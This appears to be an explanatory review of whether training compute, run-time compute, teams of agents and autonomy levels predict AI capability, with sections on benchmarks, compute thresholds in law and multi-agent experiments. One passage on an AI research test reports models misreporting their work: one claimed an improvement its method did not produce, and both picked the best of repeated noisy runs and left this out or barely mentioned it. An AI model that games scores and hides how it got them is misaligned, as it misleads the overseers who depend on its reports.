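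Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and acknowledged that no single number can describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The benchmarks also lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for about 81% of the variation, which is good enough for comparisons with compute.

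The index is fitted without information about compute or release dates, so any relation between the index and compute is not a product of the method. The compute figures are less reliable than the index. Epoch AI inferred the figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and some versions of GPT-4 from benchmark scores, so they can't be used to test how well compute predicts capability.

### How much of the variation compute explains

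Within a family of models that share a design and training data, compute predicts scores well. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens. The larger one took ten times as much compute, and in Epoch AI's data of September 2026 it scores 114, while the smaller one scores 98. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest model took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest and scores 129, while the smallest scores 115. The gain per tenfold increase is about 15 points in the older family but only about 8 in the newer one, so the slope in one family doesn't reliably predict the slope in another.

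Across model families, capability also depends on a model's release date and developer. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, used slightly less training compute than Llama 2 70B, released nine months earlier (about 7 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 8 × 10^23), but scores slightly higher (116 compared with 114).

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured these influences together. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted an equation in which a model's score depends on its compute, when it was released and which company made it. They attributed whatever the equation could not account for to the individual model.

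Compute explained about a third of the variation in scores. The company and the release period together explained about a fifth, most of it due to the company, and almost half was unexplained. Among ten major developers, the share explained by compute rose to 45%, presumably because small developers' models vary for many different reasons. These shares depend partly on the range of compute in the sample. Models near the top of that range used over 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom. In a group of models with similar compute, compute could explain very little of the variation, even if its effect on scores were the same.

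With company and period held constant, ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score from 20% to 35%, or from 50% to 69%. But compute efficiency varied widely among models from the same company. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as one at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times as much compute.

Differences between companies were also large, though some of them may come from how compute was counted. Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its efficiency, appears to use it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text that bigger models had written, and the 6ND formula leaves out the compute used for those bigger models.

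Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of their time. This is a share of a single top model's predicted score, which is different from the share of variation that compute explains. Compute contributed 77% of the score for Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The calculation assumes that compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two. Since Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would have needed 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. OpenAI has not published the real number. With a lower estimate, compute would probably still be the largest contribution, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

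### Effective compute

Forecasters use effective compute to account for better training methods as well as more computation. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

Ho and colleagues estimate this factor from the straight-line relation

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k was first measured within the three Llama families with enough data, where the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. The average was 0.168 on the original scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k fixed at this average, the values of b calculated for each leading model rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each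 year.

That central estimate has a very wide range, from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from the first two Llama families gives a factor of 4 or 5 a year. Llama 3.1 gives about 20, because its scores rise less with compute, so the method attributes more of the progress to better algorithms. Estimating k from all models at once gives about 3. Ho and colleagues think this last approach is biased toward low estimates, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

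Individual models can serve as a check on the central estimate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took very roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on the index. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125 with 3 × 10^24, a seventh as much. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, scored 131 with about 8 × 10^23. From GPT-4 to Phi-4, the compute needed to reach this level fell about 25-fold in 21 months, or sixfold a year. This matches the central estimate partly by luck, since GPT-4's compute is a rough estimate, its score could be off by five points, and Phi-4 is another of Microsoft's models trained largely on text generated by bigger models.

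When Ho and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison at ten levels of ability, the annual reduction in the compute needed ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. They also describe how such comparisons can mislead. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

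Mertens and colleagues find slower progress in methods that the whole field shares. These methods reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in their data, or about 3.5-fold a year. Companies' own methods reduced it further. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after a correction for guessing) fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in January 2023 to 2.5 × 10^21 by early 2025, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

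A single factor also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives good reason to doubt this. Its experiments compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. In tiny runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the improvements tested increased efficiency by a combined factor of only 7.9. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. At the scale of leading models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the total efficiency gain (measured in logarithms), and most of the rest came from the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Progress in methods may therefore consist of a few large steps. If so, an average annual rate would be a poor guide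 to any particular year.

The two main studies reach different conclusions about why the best models improved. Mertens and colleagues calculate that growth in compute could explain the whole improvement between the top models of 2023 and early 2025. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year, over half of the total rise of 0.55. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Ho and colleagues' frontier includes the reasoning models that OpenAI and others began to release in late 2024, while the comparison by Mertens and colleagues ends with GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model.

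### Faster progress since 2024

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training software reinforces the attempts that reach a correct answer.

The index began rising faster around the time these models appeared. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores between late 2021 and the end of 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on April 8, 2024. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date is also uncertain, with a range from March 2023 to August 2024.

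This timing is hard to explain by the arrival of reasoning models, the obvious cause, because OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models started at a higher level, the lines can only reach that level by turning upward early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction and compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall. With data up to September 2026, the frontier rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was almost 5 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

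Growth in training compute does not seem to explain the change. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. DeepSeek provides an unusually clean example, since it turned its V3 model into a reasoning model, R1, within a month. Epoch AI puts V3's training at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1's at 4.0 × 10^24, or 18% more. The index score rose from 133 to 140. Within the Llama families, a gain of that size took between three and eight times as much compute. (R1 also uses more compute for each answer, which accounts for some of the gain.)

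Reasoning training is the most likely cause of the acceleration, but this isn't certain. Developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning and more inference compute within a few months of each other, so these data can't separate their effects. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

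### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have still relied on the correlation between training compute and capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls compute the "common initial metric" for finding models that need more oversight.

In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, unless it can show that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes it has. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its benchmark results or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

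President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but two state laws use the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

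The table compares some models with these thresholds, using Epoch AI's estimates of compute and its index scores.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | EU |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | EU |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 140 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | EU and US states |
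| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | EU |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | None |

These models are here because they show how the thresholds can fail, so the table is no guide to how often that happens. But the failures are not minor. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about as well as Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model when it came out, yet the central estimate of its compute is below the American threshold. (The range for that estimate, from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes values above it.)

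A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Leading developers' training runs grow, so more models exceed it, including some that are no longer remarkable. Better methods also let smaller runs produce a given ability, so a growing number of capable models fall below it. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's figure to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. That makes sense if regulators want to follow the few most advanced models, but if they worry about a specific ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall over time.

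### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for compute in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and recommend using it only to decide which models regulators should look at more closely. Tests of those models should then determine which precautions they need. Compute is practical for the first step because it is easy to calculate and developers know roughly how much a run will take before they start it, so a regulator can act before the model exists. A threshold also spares universities and small companies, since only rich developers can afford runs large enough to cross it.

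False alarms from a first filter are tolerable because later tests will clear the harmless models. Misses are more serious because nobody examines the models that get through. More efficient training produces misses by letting developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a partial answer in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that the developers with the most compute also benefit from better methods, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and governments will have some warning before smaller developers can reproduce it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggest that the developers with the most compute won't always be first, but the argument doesn't require that.

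In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and extra compute at run time can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute, and small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Hooker also found little justification for the figures of 10^25 and 10^26. If governments insist on thresholds, Hooker would set them relative to the models released in a given period and combine compute with other indicators of risk. Hooker led research at Cohere, a company that builds relatively small models, at the time, but the evidence since has mostly supported the factual part of the argument.

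*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, compares possible regulatory thresholds by how early a regulator can know the number, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three, whereas test results are available only after training and the number of users only after release. But the report concludes that thresholds based on compute or cost "should not be used alone", because methods improve quickly, different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and training compute doesn't indicate how people will use a model. If lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter.

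Heim and Koessler propose something similar, and they and Hooker all reject compute as a measure of risk by itself. They disagree on whether an easily applied filter that misses a growing number of cases is better than the alternatives, which have their own problems. The report recommends looking at risk evaluations and real-world impact, but says there is no agreement yet on which evaluations to trust, and that developers of openly available models may not know who uses them.

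Outside checks on compute are also still mostly hypothetical. According to Ansari, the EU and the United States relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies record which chips their customers use and for how long, and software has identified AI training from such records with 95% accuracy. The software is less accurate when customers spread their training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

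### Systems unlike those in the data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one kind of system, the Transformer trained to predict text. The correlation helps predict how another model of that kind would perform with more compute. It is much less useful for a system that learns differently, because the slope, the starting level or both may change. Even reasoning models, a fairly modest change built on top of ordinary language models, altered both. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the existing trend would have underestimated the following year's progress.

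More specialized systems can depart further from the pattern. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took several thousand times more, but it can't predict protein shapes at all. The American executive order allowed for such systems by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one.

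These studies compare the compute used to train each model with that model's scores, so they don't support conclusions about the world's total computing power. Anyone applying the same slope to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would have to assume that somebody could use them all for a single training run, with enough good data to make it worthwhile.

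## Whether more computing at run time and more agents mean more capability

After training, a model's owner can still choose how much compute to spend on each problem. The model can reason for longer before it answers, make many separate attempts, or work as a team of agents. A total, such as the number of agents or the FLOP/s available to run them, is a good measure of capability only if increasing it improves the results. An increase helps a lot on some problems and hardly at all on others, depending mainly on whether the work can be divided and whether anyone can recognize a correct answer.

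### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Even if the agents don't communicate, 100 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success will include at least one success 63% of the time, and 500 attempts will do so 99% of the time.

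A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if somebody can identify it. That is easy for a program that has to pass good tests or a proof that a computer can check, but the best of 100 market forecasts is hard to identify until it is too late to use it. When there is no reliable check, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A reliable check would find the right answer within ten attempts 97% of the time, whereas taking the most frequent answer becomes more likely to select that wrong answer as the number of attempts grows.

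The formula also overestimates how much of a whole benchmark repeated attempts will solve, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, for an average of about 5%. If every problem had that average chance, 100 attempts at each would solve 99% of them. With this mix they would solve only 55%, because the model soon solves the easy half and the remaining attempts go to problems it almost never gets right.

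*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives what happens when a benchmark has many levels of difficulty, including some extremely hard problems. The share of unsolved problems eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts:

share unsolved ≈ C / k^α

The constant α is smaller when more of the problems are extremely hard. For a single problem with p = 1%, every 69 or so additional attempts halve the chance of failure. Under the power law, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many if α is 0.5. Reducing the share from 40% to 5% would then take 64 times as many. There may also be problems that a given model cannot solve in any number of attempts, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out.

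Researchers have tried to predict these gains from small samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted smooth curves to the share of problems solved and found them useful but less exact than the scaling laws for training. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows why such predictions need extra assumptions. Suppose a model tries each problem once and solves 1% of them. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each would solve about 63%. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, 100 attempts would still solve 1%. Testing more problems once each can't distinguish these cases.

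### Longer reasoning

Many tasks are chains, in which each step builds on the one before. If a chain has 100 steps, each 99% reliable, and no error can be corrected, it succeeds 0.99^100 = 37% of the time. Additional agents can't share out the steps, because each step has to wait for the previous one. They could each attempt the whole chain, and five attempts would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 90%. But that only helps if someone can tell which attempt worked and no mistake does irreversible damage.

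Catching errors along the way takes much less computing than repeating the whole chain. An agent that notices every failed step and retries it once would succeed 99% of the time and would need only about one extra step on average, plus the computing used for checking. Five attempts at the whole chain take 500 steps and succeed less often. So longer reasoning could be very valuable, provided the model uses the extra time to find its mistakes.

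Reasoning models do seem to benefit from more computing at run time in mathematics and programming, where their scores have risen quickly. The results are weaker for questions of fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared accuracy at different lengths of reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5% on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts, when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium. High effort used more than twice as many tokens but brought no further gain. Some models, such as GPT-5 mini, made up more false answers when they reasoned for longer. This is not very surprising, since a model is unlikely to discover a fact it doesn't know by reasoning.

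*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found a similar plateau. It tested four models on FRAMES and on another set of questions that each take four linked facts to answer. Average accuracy rose from 29% with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens to 42% with a limit of 1,000, but was only 43% at 10,000, partly because the models didn't use their full allowance. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash typically stopped before 300.

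Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) showed this on tasks built for the purpose, because accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that length does not itself improve results. Extra compute works best when it produces varied lines of reasoning that can be judged reliably.

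### One agent or a team

Teams of agents usually use far more tokens than single agents, so a fair comparison has to give both the same token budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team design. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated, or did both.

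| Task | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Computer administration | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results differed enormously between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines what they found. The *Minecraft* tasks require crafting objects in the right order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every agent could already see both, and spent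 much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues conclude that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is a rough rule at best. Some teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where one agent succeeded 63% of the time, and most gained little or nothing on computer administration, where one agent succeeded 34% of the time. Whether the task can be divided among agents seems to matter more. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and messages between agents use up some of those tokens, leaving very few for each member of a team of four.

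Tran and Kiela explain with information theory why messages cost something. An agent's message to a colleague derives from what the agent has read, so it can't contain more information about the correct answer than the original material did:

information about the answer in the message ≤ information about the answer in the original

A single agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly therefore can't do worse than a team that passes summaries along. In the experiment, the single agent did better than all five team designs at most budgets, but the gap nearly disappeared as the budget grew. The table shows the most consistent team design, in which two agents debate and a third combines their answers.

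| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Debating team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Real models don't make perfect use of everything they read, so a team of agents can sometimes outperform a single agent. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the text with random words to make it harder to use. With 30% replaced, the single agent still did better than a team whose members worked in sequence, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. Long, messy records of an agent's work may be more like the corrupted text than like a clean question.

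A team can also be worthwhile simply because it finishes sooner. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel and n agents share it equally, Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers, gives the greatest possible gain in speed:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if a fifth can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one to five agents on sets of 20 small programming jobs. When 18 of the jobs were independent, teams worked about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, significantly below the limit of 3.6. When 16 of the jobs depended on each other, teams gained almost nothing. The experiment measured time rather than ability, but the same dependencies limit how much adding chips can help with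 a job.

Adding agents always uses more tokens but doesn't always improve performance. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), three agents outperformed five with one model, and five eventually outperformed seven with another.

### Many small teams

Teams look better in the largest of these experiments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up a program for AI chips or writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Software could score every attempt. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Teams had no leader, and their members shared a forum where they could post and read notes.

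Wang and colleagues compared different ways of using 100 agents. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. On four tasks, they also tried one team of 100. The ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30%, and it did worse than a team of 64 on all four.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best of N attempts. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for large N

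expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

If results are normally distributed, the best result improves very slowly with more attempts, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of their number. On average, the best of 10 attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it.

In classifying the nodes of a network, single agents scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. From these figures, the formula's exact version predicts a score of about 82 for the best of 100 agents. Teams of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5, and for the best of ten teams it predicts 92. So the teams gain more from working together than they lose by making fewer attempts. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is just the average for a team of that size.

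Doubling an agent's working time on the same task helped much less, raising its average score from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same computing time as one agent working for 12, and gained 5.4 points.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, but the conditions were very different. Wang and colleagues' agents had hours to work, while Kim and colleagues' agents had a few thousand tokens. A team's score in Wang and colleagues' study was also the best result that any member submitted, so one member's mistake couldn't spoil the others' work. Teams did worse when they were given a manager. The exact gains are uncertain, however, because each task had only ten teams of ten agents, so the score for the best of ten teams comes from a single set of teams.

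More agents can partly make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues compared teams of Qwen agents with five separate agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. At the same total cost, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the task of writing a mathematical proof, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents, but eight Qwen teams, which together cost as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, scored 52.0 to the five agents' 47.9. The compute needed for a job therefore depends on the model, and a model can look more capable when its user can afford to make and check more attempts.

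### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop infinite speed in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000.

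OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent.

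The work was expensive for a mathematical proof but used little compute compared with training a large model. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens written for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens written for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published the size of the model it used, but even with a trillion active parameters, writing them would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, although the estimate leaves out everything the agents read.

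The result is strong evidence that a large amount of run-time compute can achieve extraordinary things. Proofs are close to an ideal use for it because thousands of agents can follow different ideas, failed attempts do no harm, and one correct proof is enough. Lean will reject a wrong proof even if it looks convincing.

The effect of the number of agents is much harder to determine. The same effort used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours to produce a related result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. That is around 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would also have solved Navier–Stokes, or whether 10,000 would have failed on a second try.

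OpenAI's researchers also guided the work. After the Euler result, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to an improved version of the model. Any of these changes might have mattered more than a tenfold increase in agents.

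Earlier human work also makes it harder to tell what produced the Euler result. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had already proved a version of it in August, with the help of language models and an approach developed by two other mathematicians. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumor related to their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

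### Inventing a training method

A month later, Epoch AI published a test with a much less impressive outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, for experiments but had no internet access.

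GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have adapted existing methods rather than invented one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement that its method did not produce.

Both models were aiming for a noisy score, because two nearly identical training runs can give different results, whereas in Lean a lucky run can't make a false proof pass. The models exploited the noise by repeating such runs and picking the best, which is misleading. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the formula for the best of N attempts puts the best of ten runs about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeated runs in its report, and Sol left them out, so researchers had to go through the work themselves to find out how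 good it was.

Besides lacking ideas, the models seem to have struggled to carry out the experiments well. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method during training, but they still didn't fully match its results.

AI does better when the research question is fixed. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight scored problems from AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half as much computing for experiments, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Each run had at most 40 H100-hours. Epoch AI's models had 75 times as many chip-hours but achieved much less on a more open task.

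The model that directs the experiments matters too. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models a research task with a clear score and found large differences in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method.

The two cases differ in the model, the number of agents, the amount of human help and, most importantly, how easily anyone could check the answers, so together they don't show that research becomes possible somewhere between thousands and millions of dollars of compute. The problems were also unusual choices. OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes because it looked promising, and its announcement reports a solution to only one of the other problems it tried, Euler. Epoch AI chose a single successful human method as its standard, and other methods might be easier or harder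 to rediscover.

Measuring the rate of return on compute would require several runs at each of several budgets, with the same model, problem and instructions. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they used a small model and no more than 100 agents.

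## Defining degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the other common shortcut for judging AI. It has no unit like the FLOP, so researchers have sorted systems into levels, mostly by how a person and a machine share the work. These levels help people decide how closely to supervise a system, but they are much less useful for judging what it can do.

### Who decides and who acts

Such levels are much older than today's AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and ranked ten ways for an operator and a computer to divide a job:

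| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the operator has decided |
| 2 | Helps by listing the options |
| 3 | Also suggests one option |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the operator may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the operator approves |
| 6 | Chooses an action and tells the operator in time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports afterwards |
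| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in practice because a level 6 system goes ahead if the operator is distracted and doesn't answer, whereas a level 5 system waits. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system reports to the operator afterwards.

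A high level of autonomy doesn't require much skill. In an experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could program a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the nut didn't come off, the program repeated the turn. Once it did, the arm put the nut in a box. The computer did the whole job while the program ran.

The best-known successor is the Society of Automotive Engineers' 0-to-5 scale for self-driving cars. At its level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no driver under those conditions. Sheridan and Verplank's level 4 gives the computer far less autonomy, because a person still has to carry out the action. Such mismatches are common because, as the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) explains,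 manufacturers have defined levels of automation to fit their own industries.

### Separate scales for performance and autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes one scale for AI performance and another for autonomy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The table lists both scales, but a system can be at different levels on each.

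| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Emerging: at least as good as an unskilled person | Tool: automates minor parts of a task |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator: works as an equal partner |
| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Expert: leads the work, with guidance from a person |
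| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: works fully autonomously |

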